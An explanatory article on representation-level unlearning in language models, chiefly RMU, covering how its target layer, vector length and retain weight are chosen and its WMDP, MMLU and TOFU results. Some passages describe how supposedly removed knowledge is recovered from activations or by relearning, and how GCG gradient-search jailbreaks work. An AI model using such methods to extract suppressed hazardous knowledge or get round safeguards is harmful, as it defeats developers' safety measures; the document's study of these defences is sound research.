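# Unlearning by perturbing hidden activations: how the layer and the strength are chosen

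## What representation-level unlearning is meant to do

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on some of its data. For a large language model, that data may be a private person's details, a copyrighted book, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Representation-level unlearning works on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, and not only on the words it outputs.

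### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. Most current models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

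The layers do not replace the vector they receive. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each part of a layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

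$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The activation $h_\ell$ is the model's vector for one token after layer $\ell$. Papers also call it a hidden state or a representation. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

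Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A fact that the model retrieves in a middle layer is therefore still present near the last layer, and a disturbance that unlearning introduces in a middle layer also reaches every later one.

Researchers describe disturbances to an activation with two measurements, length and cosine. The length (or norm) of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. The cosine between two vectors compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have cosine 1 although the second is twice as long. A disturbance can stretch an activation, turn it, or do both.

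*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures a layer's contribution as the difference between the residual stream before and after it. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the length of these contributions relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. The choice of which layer to perturb therefore probably matters.

### The problem to be solved

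Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the unlearning problem in its standard form. A developer has trained a model on a dataset that is divided into a forget set, which represents the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The aim is to adjust the model until it behaves like one trained only on the retain set. Retraining from scratch would achieve this by definition, but it is usually too expensive for a large model, so every practical method is an approximation. The approximation has to remove the knowledge in the forget set and keep the model useful. A model that responds "I don't know" to everything meets the first requirement in some sense, but fails the second.

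This formulation assumes that someone can identify the training texts that carry the unwanted knowledge, which is rarely possible for hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore collected a forget set to stand in for those texts, using biology papers for one domain and GitHub passages for another. The hope is that training on these samples of a domain makes the model lose the whole domain, including material that none of the samples contain. Their retain set, general Wikipedia text, is also a stand-in.

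Unlearning can therefore mean either making a model match one that never saw certain data or reducing one of its capabilities. A method can do well at one goal and badly at the other.

### Penalising the outputs

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next token more probable. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure on the forget set with the sign reversed, which makes the correct token less probable. A variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set at the same time.

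Gradient ascent alone tends to ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues found that general performance quickly fell to zero and the model ended up producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They attribute this to the procedure having no stopping point, because the penalty is the logarithm of a probability, and that logarithm can fall without limit. In a simple classifier, they show that an example still changes the weights about as much after the model has forgotten it as it did before.

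Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), removes that push. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the forget-set answer $y$ for the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive setting (unrelated to the β of Adaptive RMU, a later method). Once the answer has become much less probable than it was originally, the fraction is close to zero, the loss is close to zero too, and the example stops driving training. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

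Gradient ascent and NPO both compute their loss from the model's output probabilities. Training may change weights in any layer, but the objective does not require activations in earlier layers to change. A small adjustment in the later layers satisfies the objective if it is enough to lower the probability of the answer.

### The case for going inside

Output-level unlearning methods can change a model's outputs without removing the underlying information, which someone could still extract from the weights or activations. Representation-level methods are meant to address this problem. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this now-common argument.

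Information can remain in a model's activations without affecting its output, because softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores. Suppose training alters the final matrix so that moving an activation along a certain direction raises every score by the same amount. Whatever the activation encodes along that direction is then still there but has no effect on the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that the information visible in the output can be zero while the information in the activation is arbitrarily large.

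The theorem shows only that this can happen, so Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether it does by training small decoders to generate answers directly from the activations of unlearned models. One test question was what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder attached to its layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005.

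Two other kinds of evidence support this. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations for the same input before and after unlearning and found that their cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers, then dropped sharply. This is what one would expect if the lower layers still functioned as before, but it doesn't prove that a particular fact survives, since a fact might occupy only a small part of the vector. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a little further training often restored the lost performance.

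Representation-level methods compute the loss on a model's hidden activations. The best known, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), trains the model to map forget-set activations at a chosen layer to a fixed random vector, which leaves little usable information for later layers.

An output-level loss can leave knowledge in place, which is a plausible reason to act on activations, but it does not guarantee that a loss on activations at one layer will remove the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered information from models treated with RMU as well.

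### WMDP and MMLU

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, which cost more than 200,000 dollars to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge, but leave out that knowledge itself because publishing it would spread it. For example, someone who wants to develop a new virus would first need to understand published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, so questions can cover that research.

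Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on the proxy probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan.

The evaluator counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model with no relevant knowledge gets about a quarter of the questions right, so accuracy near 25% counts as success. Accuracy far below 25% would not be better, because a model must have some information about the right answers to avoid them reliably.

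Accuracy of 25% is still weak evidence on its own. Reisizadeh and colleagues observe that a method can reach it just by changing how the model ranks a few candidate tokens at a single position, and that a model that fails every question might still reveal the information in free text. A cruder method could also reach 25% by breaking the model.

Unlearning papers therefore report a second score beside WMDP, usually on MMLU, which should stay the same after unlearning. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Random guessing would again score 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates that experts would score about 90%.

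The average can stay nearly the same even when the score on one subject drops sharply, though. If every subject counted equally, a fall in virology from 50% to 25% would lower the overall score by less than half a percentage point. Subjects close to the forget set therefore need to be checked separately.

### TOFU and the oracle model

Neither test can show what a model would be like if it had never seen the forget set. *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), supplies that comparison. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are fictitious, a model can learn about them only from the researchers' fine-tuning. They fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (the 1%, 5% and 10% splits). They also fine-tune a second copy of the original model on only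 the remaining authors. This oracle model, which Maini and colleagues call the retain model, is as close to perfect unlearning as anyone can get.

The comparison uses a quantity called the truth ratio. For each forget-set question, it divides the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, after adjusting for answer length. A statistical test then checks whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the oracle could come from the same distribution, and the p-value of this test is the forget quality. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. High values are easier to get with less data, and the 1% split has 40 questions while the 10% split has 400, so scores from different splits are not directly comparable. Even so, none of the four basic methods that Maini and colleagues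 tried reached 0.05 on the 1% split.

The other TOFU score, model utility, measures how well the model retains what it should keep. The benchmark tests the model on the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. These are increasingly distant from the forget set, so the results show how far any damage spreads. The original version of the score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, which falls sharply if any one of them is near zero.

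Using the oracle as the standard changes what counts as a good answer. Kim and colleagues give the example of a question about a geology author born in Karachi, whose name in the forget set is Hina Ameen. The oracle confidently names somebody else, so a model that declines to answer does not match it, although a developer might want a refusal if the question were about pathogens. The RMU model still gave the name Hina Ameen.

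An oracle can also be used to test whether the activations carry the facts. Kim and colleagues ran the oracle on forget-set questions and, at one layer, replaced its activation at the current position with the one from the model that knew the answers. The oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens without this replacement, presumably because many of them follow from the wording of the question, and 100% with it. Replacing the activation just below the output would work almost by construction, so the informative results are that many replacements succeeded at intermediate layers and that the depth needed varied widely between inputs. This is good evidence that the activations contain something worth removing.

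Whether current methods remove it better than NPO does is less clear. In the same paper's TOFU results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 5% split, NPO had a higher forget quality than RMU (0.24 against 0.14), though NPO's scores varied widely between runs, and RMU kept more utility (0.94 against 0.86). On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, RMU had the higher forget quality (0.39 against zero).

### The choices a practitioner faces

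Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. Li and colleagues applied RMU to the open model Zephyr-7B and lowered its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. When Kim and colleagues ran RMU on the same model as a baseline, biology accuracy fell only from 64.7% to 45.2%, and MMLU fell from 58.9% to 51.2%. The set-ups differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any single setting. But the two biology scores after unlearning differ by 14 points, which is more than the 8 points by which TULIP, the new method in the second paper, beat RMU.

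Anyone who uses such a method has to choose the target layer, whose activations the method disturbs. They also have to choose the strength of the disturbance, which depends on the length of the vector that the activations move toward (the coefficient c in RMU) and on how heavily the training penalises changes on the retain set (the retain weight α). The vector also needs a direction, which RMU draws at random, whereas LUNAR steers toward activations associated with refusing to answer. The retain set determines which knowledge the training actively protects, and Li and colleagues found that the model relearned what it was supposed to lose when these texts were too close to the forget set. The choice of tests affects all the other choices, because a setting that does best on four-choice accuracy may do poorly when tested with a decoder trained on the activations.

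## How training pushes activations toward a random vector

RMU trains a model to minimize two distances at the target layer. The first is between the model's activations on forget-set text and a fixed target vector. The second is between its activations on retain-set text and the original model's activations on the same text.

### One step of training

Li and colleagues start with two copies of a model. They train one and freeze the other so that its activations stay available for comparison. Before training, they choose the target layer ℓ, the coefficient c and the retain weight α. They also draw a random unit vector u by picking each entry independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then scaling the result to length 1. The target vector is c·u, which has length c. They keep u fixed throughout training.

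One training step uses a forget text and a retain text:

1. Run the forget text through the model in training as far as layer ℓ, and take the activation at every token.
2. Compute the squared distance from each of these activations to c·u, and average over the tokens. This is the forget loss.
3. Run the retain text through both copies as far as layer ℓ. Compute the squared distance between their two activations at every token, and average again. This is the retain loss.
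4. Multiply the retain loss by α and add it to the forget loss.
5. Adjust weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ so that the total falls. Leave every other layer as it was.

In symbols:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert h_\ell(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert h_\ell(t) - h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

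$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $x_f$ is a forget text of $L_f$ tokens, $x_r$ is a retain text of $L_r$ tokens, and $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ of the model being trained. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over texts.

The forget loss can't fall below zero, whereas the loss minimized in gradient ascent has no lower bound. The forget loss reaches zero when every forget-set activation equals the target, and the push on each activation is proportional to its distance from the target.

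To remove two domains, Li and colleagues alternated between one update on biology texts and one on cybersecurity texts. They kept training short, trying 150, 300 and 500 updates. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) later reran the method in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, using 500 updates on batches of four texts. They cut off each biology text at 512 tokens and each cybersecurity text at 768.

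### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the activation for one token of a forget text is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. Let u be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and let c be 6.5, the value that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B. The target c·u is then (3.9, 5.2, 0), and the forget loss for this token is

$$(1-3.9)^2 + (2-5.2)^2 + (2-0)^2 = 8.41 + 10.24 + 4 = 22.65$$

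Turning the activation to point along u while keeping its length at 3 would lower the loss to 12.25. Stretching it to length 6.5 without turning it would lower the loss only to 22.53. Doing both would lower it to zero. Turning lowers the loss more than stretching in this example, but the reverse would be true if c were 65.

Suppose the activation of a token from a retain text has drifted by a distance of 0.1 from where the frozen model puts it. The squared distance is 0.01. With α at 1200, again the Zephyr setting, this drift adds 12 to the total loss, more than half of what the forget token contributes. A drift of about 0.14 would add as much as the forget token, whose activation has to move a distance of 4.8 to reach its target. The multiplier is large because squaring makes small drifts very small, and they would otherwise hardly count.

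### What three layers can do

Steps 1 to 3 stop at layer ℓ, so training doesn't need to run the later layers. Li and colleagues found that computing the loss at one layer and updating three layers was sufficient in practice. This saved enough memory for them to work on larger models. For Zephyr-7B, the target layer ℓ is 7, and training changes only layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32.

Within those three layers they train only the feed-forward parts, reasoning that these store the model's knowledge. A feed-forward part consists of many neurons. Each has input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which determine what vector it then adds to the residual stream. The released code trains only the output weights, according to *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from a summer 2024 mentoring programme. The note's hypothesis is that neurons which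 already fired on hazardous text end up adding the target vector instead of what they added before. Its preliminary experiments to test this were inconclusive.

The two losses together require these layers to treat the same word differently depending on the text. "The" and "of" occur in both virology papers and Wikipedia articles, but the activation for "the" has to move to c·u in a forget text and stay where it was in a retain text. Because the token is the same, the layers can only distinguish the two cases by the context that attention has already mixed into the activation by layer 5 or so. The trained layers therefore have to work something like a switch. The research note describes RMU in much the same way, as adding a large random vector to the residual stream in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing.

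Measurements of the models' activations are consistent with this picture. The note compares the released RMU version of Zephyr with the original at the last token of a handful of hazardous prompts. Their activations start to differ sharply at the output of layer 7 (the input to layer 8), and the length of the RMU model's activations jumps at the same point. Li and colleagues tracked activation lengths in the larger model Yi-34B during training. The lengths rose sharply on forget texts after about 200 updates. They stayed close to the frozen model's on general biology and general computing texts, even though those texts played no part in the loss. This suggests that the effect is selective, but length is only a partial check because activations of the same length can point in different directions.

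Later work has mostly kept the three-layer window. *REVS* (2024), which ran RMU as a baseline for removing sensitive strings such as email addresses, targeted layer 7 and trained layers 5 to 7 on both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J-6B, although its values for c and α differed widely between runs. Dang and colleagues also used a three-layer window, but list this as a limitation because training a different set of layers might generalise differently. Work as recent as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on RMU and Adaptive RMU.

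### How random the random vector is

A "random vector" sounds like one that could point anywhere. RMU's target cannot, because every entry of u is zero or positive.

If two vectors have thousands of entries drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1), the cosine between them is about 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. The product of two matching entries averages ½ × ½ = ¼ and the square of one entry averages ⅓, so the cosine is close to ¼ ÷ ⅓. This figure is calculated from the sampling rule, not taken from a published measurement. By the same reasoning, every draw has a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal. If the entries came from a bell curve centred on zero, two draws would have a cosine near 0.

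So all the vectors RMU can realistically draw lie in a fairly narrow cone. Getting the same result after repeating the training with a new random seed is weak evidence that direction does not matter, because the new vector lies in the same cone. The research note found two added directions in the Zephyr model, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. If both came from this sampling rule, the target vectors pointed in similar directions before training began.

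*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) states the same rule for RMU and also tries a variant that draws its noise from a normal distribution. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the perturbation ignores which features of an activation carry the unwanted knowledge. This is true because RMU fixes u before the model processes any forget text.

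### CUT, the version before RMU

The first release of WMDP, in March 2024, came with a different method, called CUT. It also pushed activations on hazardous text toward a chosen vector, but that vector was meant to make the activations resemble those of a novice in the field. When they announced CUT, Li and colleagues reported that it reduced accuracy on WMDP, which then had 4,157 questions, to chance and left accuracy on MMLU nearly unchanged.

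They then ran further ablations, which remove one part of a method to test whether it matters. They concluded that CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and that the novice direction contributed nothing. RMU, the simplified method that followed, replaces the novice direction with a random one of the same length, and they report that it performs just as well.

This negative result is useful because it suggests that the target does not have to represent ignorance, or anything else, for accuracy to fall. It doesn't show that all directions are equally good, because RMU's random directions are so similar to one another. In the published paper, the search over settings that compares the method with its rivals and the test of whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge both still use the earlier method from the first release.

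### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning, except in the last column, which gives the MT-Bench score, GPT-4's rating of conversation quality.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
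| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

"The WMDP Benchmark" describes the Zephyr and Yi scores after RMU as near random, which is accurate for Zephyr in biology. RMU removed about 84% of its margin over chance there, but its score of 31.2% is still well outside the range expected from guessing. On the 1,273 biology questions, a model that guessed would score within about 2.4 points of 25% nineteen times out of twenty.

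The chemistry scores serve as a control because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, being unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Zephyr's score did not change, Mixtral's barely changed, and Yi's fell by about three points. A method that simply broke the model on technical questions would have lowered all three. The MMLU averages also suggest that the damage was selective, though they hide much larger losses in a few neighbouring subjects such as virology.

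Pushing activations toward a random vector clearly outperformed the other methods on Zephyr, the only model on which Li and colleagues ran the comparison. Of the three alternatives, SCRUB lowered the biology score the most, to 43.8%, but it also cut MMLU to 51.2% and the conversation score to 1.43. LLMU left biology at 59.5% and still reduced the conversation score to 1.00. SSD kept a higher conversation score (5.48) but had the lowest MMLU score of the three, 40.7%. The setting may explain some of this, since Li and colleagues note that SCRUB is known to do badly when most of the relevant training data is unavailable, as it is here.

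WMDP left out 122 biology questions that were judged too sensitive to release. Zephyr's accuracy on these was about the same as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. RMU's training data consisted of papers and included neither set of questions, so this is decent evidence that RMU affects a domain rather than a list of facts.

Dang and colleagues reran the method on Zephyr with the same layer, c and α, and got 28.8% on biology, 28.8% on cybersecurity and 56.8% on MMLU. These figures are close to the originals, so the results are reproducible, even though Kim and colleagues got much weaker ones when they used the method as a baseline.

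### Why the answers fail

Training changes three early layers and leaves the layers that turn an activation into an answer unchanged. Li and colleagues' explanation is that longer activations in early layers are difficult for later layers to process.

Suppose training succeeded perfectly, so that every token of a question about a pathogen had the activation c·u at layer 7. The later layers would then receive the same vector at every position, whatever the question was. Attention could not introduce any differences, because it takes weighted averages of vectors computed from other tokens, and any average of identical vectors is that same vector. The next-token scores would therefore be the same at every position and for every question. An evaluator comparing the scores for A, B, C and D would find the same letter on top each time, and that letter would be right a quarter of the time if the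 correct answers were spread evenly over the letters.

Free text from a real RMU model looks like a slightly imperfect version of this. The research note gives two examples from Zephyr. Asked about drug resistance in influenza, the model produced the word "The" a couple of times and then endless line breaks. Asked how a processor's instruction mode affects exploits, it produced a run of disconnected words, then also repeated "The" and line breaks. A constant input would lead to repetition, but the disconnected words suggest that some variation still gets through.

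How much of the old activation gets through depends on whether training replaces it or only adds a larger vector to it. In the worked example, the three layers would have to add (2.9, 3.2, −2) to this activation to hit the target exactly, and a different vector to every other activation. A simpler change is to add c·u itself to every forget-set activation, which turns this one into (4.9, 7.2, 2). Its loss drops from 22.65 to 9, its length rises from 3 to 8.9, and its cosine with u is 0.97, so by most measures the push has worked. But the part of the original activation at right angles to u, which has length 2.04, is unchanged.

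The surviving part's length was 68% of the activation's before the addition and is 23% after it. Because each layer in these models rescales its input to a standard size before using it, later layers receive that part at about a third of its former strength. This would explain why length mattered in the CUT experiments, since a longer added vector weakens everything else more. The surviving part is still present, though, so a high cosine with u cannot show that the information is gone. Li and colleagues could not extract the answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, but that test also has limits.

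### The token-confidence analysis

Dang and colleagues turned the idea of a constant input into a formal argument. They assume complete success up to a small error: after unlearning, every token in a forget text has the activation

$$h_\ell = c\,u + \epsilon$$

where the entries of ε are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance η. Let g stand for everything the model does between layer ℓ and the last layer, and W for the final matrix, which produces the token scores (also called logits). The scores for the next token are then W g(c·u + ε).

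The function g is too complicated to analyse directly, so they replace it with a straight-line approximation around c·u:

$$g(c\,u+\epsilon) \approx g(c\,u) + J\epsilon$$

where the matrix J holds the slopes of g at that point. Sums and multiples of bell-curve variables are again bell-curve variables, and so the scores follow a normal distribution:

$$\text{scores} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(W g(c\,u),\ \eta\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top}\right)$$

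The first term in the brackets is the mean. It depends only on the target vector and the layers after ℓ, which training does not change, so it is the same for every question. Differences between questions remain only in ε, which reaches the output as noise around a fixed set of scores. Dang and colleagues interpret this as randomness in the scores. They connect it with earlier findings that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs and when they answer incorrectly, and conclude that RMU makes the model produce wrong or nonsensical answers by lowering its confidence in its tokens.

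The first half of that conclusion is well supported if the assumption holds. The step to low confidence is much less secure.

The approximation is accurate only for small errors. For example, take the function z² at z = 6.5. For an error of 0.1, the straight line gives 43.55 and the true value is 43.56. For an error of 3, it gives 81.25 and the true value is 90.25. The function g consists of about two dozen nonlinear layers, and nobody has established how small ε must be for the straight line to be close. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinearity prevents a complete analysis.

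Even a perfect approximation would not imply low confidence. A normal distribution can be centered on any value of W g(c·u), including one in which a single token scores far above the rest. The model would then repeat that token with high confidence regardless of the question, which could explain the endless line breaks.

Their inference about c has a similar gap. They suggest that a larger c could make the scores more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But u is fixed throughout training, so c·u does not vary from one question to the next. The variance in their argument is across different draws of u, and each model has only one draw. A larger c may still affect the slopes in J, and they say only that it "could" make the scores more random.

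The assumption has partial support. They measured the cosine between u and the activations of forget texts, and found that it rises with c and clusters near 1 at the larger values of c they tried. But as the worked example shows, a model that merely adds c·u would also produce a cosine near 1. They also took these measurements on the training texts, whereas the accuracy figures come from questions in a different format.

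### Does confidence fall?

To test this conclusion, Dang and colleagues measured MaxLogit, the highest score a model gives to any token in its vocabulary at each generation step. They gave the original Zephyr and the RMU version all 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP and had each model generate 30 tokens per question, always choosing the most probable token. The original model's MaxLogit values were widely spread, while the RMU model's were concentrated in a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred on a lower value.

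The lower centre is the paper's evidence for reduced confidence, but it is only suggestive because MaxLogit is the highest score, not a probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a model choosing between two tokens gives the first 88% whether it scores them 10 and 8 or 5 and 3. If RMU lowers all scores by the same amount, MaxLogit falls and confidence stays the same. Measuring the top token's probability, or its lead over the second token, would have settled whether confidence fell. The paper also reports the comparison only for WMDP questions, so it doesn't show how far scores drop on harmless ones.

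The narrowing seems more informative. If the scores no longer depend much on the question, the highest score should be similar across questions, and it was. So the measurement supports the constant-input explanation better than it supports the claim about confidence.

The same assumption implies that jailbreaks based on gradient search should fail. In these attacks, the attacker computes how a small change to each token of the prompt would affect the probability of a harmful answer, swaps in the most promising tokens, and repeats. If the activation at layer ℓ is c·u regardless of the tokens, changing a token changes almost nothing downstream, so the gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker little basis for choosing tokens. Li and colleagues had run such an attack, called GCG, on Yi-34B. It broke the original model's refusals in under 50 steps, but the RMU model was still producing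 gibberish after 2,500. This result fits the prediction, though the experiment used only one prompt from each domain.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, want to detect when a model is unsure, but they lack hard questions to train a detector on. Instead, they make a copy of the model unsure about easy questions and train a small classifier on that copy's activations to predict whether its answers are right. If unlearning produces something like real uncertainty, the classifier should also work on the original model.

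Hager and colleagues tried RMU as one way of making the copy, in a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-3B with 400 questions of mixed difficulty. Calibration error, the gap between predicted confidence and the actual share of correct answers, fell from 0.230 for a classifier trained on the unmodified model to 0.172 with RMU. The score for ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, went from 0.687 to 0.679, a difference too small to be meaningful with 400 questions. Gradient ascent did better on both measures, with 0.077 and 0.748, and NPO did worse than no unlearning. The researchers therefore used gradient ascent for unlearning in their main experiments, alongside dropout, which adds random noise inside the model.

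The fall in calibration error is compatible with Dang and colleagues' account but supports it only weakly. A copy as confident as before would have given the classifier little to learn from. However, a classifier can become better calibrated just by predicting lower confidence for every input, and the unchanged ranking score suggests that something like this happened. The test also measures how well a classifier transfers, not how confident the RMU model is in its tokens.

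## Setting the strength of the perturbation

The strength of RMU depends on the target vector's length c and on the retain weight α. Li and colleagues searched for settings separately for each model, and their values of c ranged from 6.5 to 300.

### What c does to an activation

If training succeeded completely, c would hardly matter, because every forget-set activation would equal c·u and point in the same direction whatever its length. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proves a version of this by showing that, for any u and any c ≥ 0, a measure of the statistical dependence between the activations and the next token is at most a certain multiple of RMU's forget loss. A forget loss near zero therefore means that this dependence is small, even if the target is the zero vector.

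The target's length, c, matters because training in practice stops short of the target and each later layer rescales its input to a standard size. Suppose an activation misses its target by a distance of 1. If c is 6.5, the error is about 15% as long as the target. But if c is zero, the error is the whole activation, and the next layer scales it back up along with any information it carries.

The earlier example, with activation (1, 2, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), shows the effect when a model simply adds c·u to the activation:

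| c | New length | Cosine with u | Part at right angles to u, as a share of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 3.0 | 0.73 | 68% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.84 | 54% |
| 6.5 | 8.9 | 0.97 | 23% |
| 65 | 67.2 | 1.00 | 3% |

A larger c turns the activation toward u and also lengthens it. No source derives why longer activations should be hard for later layers to process, but the architecture suggests a reason. A later layer can only add to the residual stream, and because it rescales its input first, the vector it adds doesn't grow with the stream. A vector of length 1 can turn an activation of length 3 by up to 19 degrees, but it can turn an activation of length 67 by less than one degree. To undo the perturbation, the later layers would have to add a vector close to −c·u, which they weren't trained to do.

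### Accuracy and alignment as c rises

Dang and colleagues ran RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B with several values of c. With a larger c, accuracy on WMDP fell faster during training and tended to end lower. Accuracy on MMLU also fell significantly, so the largest value of c was not the best. They say in their conference slides that c needs a "sweetspot".

The forget-set activations also aligned more closely with u as c rose, just as they do in the table, where the model only adds c·u.

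*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tested smaller values of c (0, 1 and 5) at layers 11, 22 and 33. It measured the G-effect, which uses gradients to estimate how an unlearning objective affects performance on the forget and retain data. The results were unstable across values of c, especially at the shallow and deep layers, and the effects on the two kinds of data looked very similar. The paper compares this to the excessive unlearning of gradient ascent and warns that a target very far from the original activation can cause extremely large weight updates. It recommends perturbing middle layers by default, which is hard to reconcile with what Dang and colleagues found when they moved the target layer.

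### One value of c at every depth

Dang and colleagues kept c at 6.5 on Zephyr and tried every target layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked only at layers 3 to 10.

The split corresponds to the length of the activations, which tends to grow with depth as layers add to the residual stream. In the early layers, forget-set activations start shorter than 6.5 and lengthen rapidly toward it during training. In the middle and later layers, they start longer than 6.5 and stay the same length throughout training, and the forget loss doesn't converge. Dang and colleagues conclude that c should be larger than the length of the forget-set activations at the chosen layer.

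### Why training does not shrink long activations

This failure is odd because the loss still has a gradient. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives the gradient with respect to an activation h as proportional to h − c·u. An activation of length 40 is further from a target of length 6.5 than an activation of length 2 is, so its gradient is larger and mostly pushes it to become shorter. Dang and colleagues observe that the activations don't move but don't explain why. The retain penalty, the number of steps and the three-layer update could each contribute.

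The retain penalty is strong enough to stop unlearning. In a separate experiment with Adaptive RMU, the variant described below, Dang and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia retain set with biology and computing texts that overlapped heavily with the forget set, and kept the other settings the same. With layer 7 as the target, Zephyr's biology accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%.

A fixed α also penalizes the same proportional drift more heavily in deeper layers, where activations are longer. At α = 1200, if a retain-set activation drifts by 1% of its length, the penalty is 0.48 for an activation of length 2 and 192 for one of length 40.

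The number of training steps limits how far the weights can move, and a stronger perturbation doesn't raise that limit. Dang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however steep the loss is. At their learning rate of 0.00005, a weight can move about 0.025 over 500 steps.

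In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) found that extra training steps can matter for RMU on the small model Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with block 21 of 28 as the target layer. The model did not meet preset limits on forgetting and damage in a first run capped at 600 steps, but it met them at step 1,000 when the cap was raised to 1,500. The target vector was 3.5 times as long as the average activation, so the run slowly lengthened activations and provides little evidence about shrinking them.

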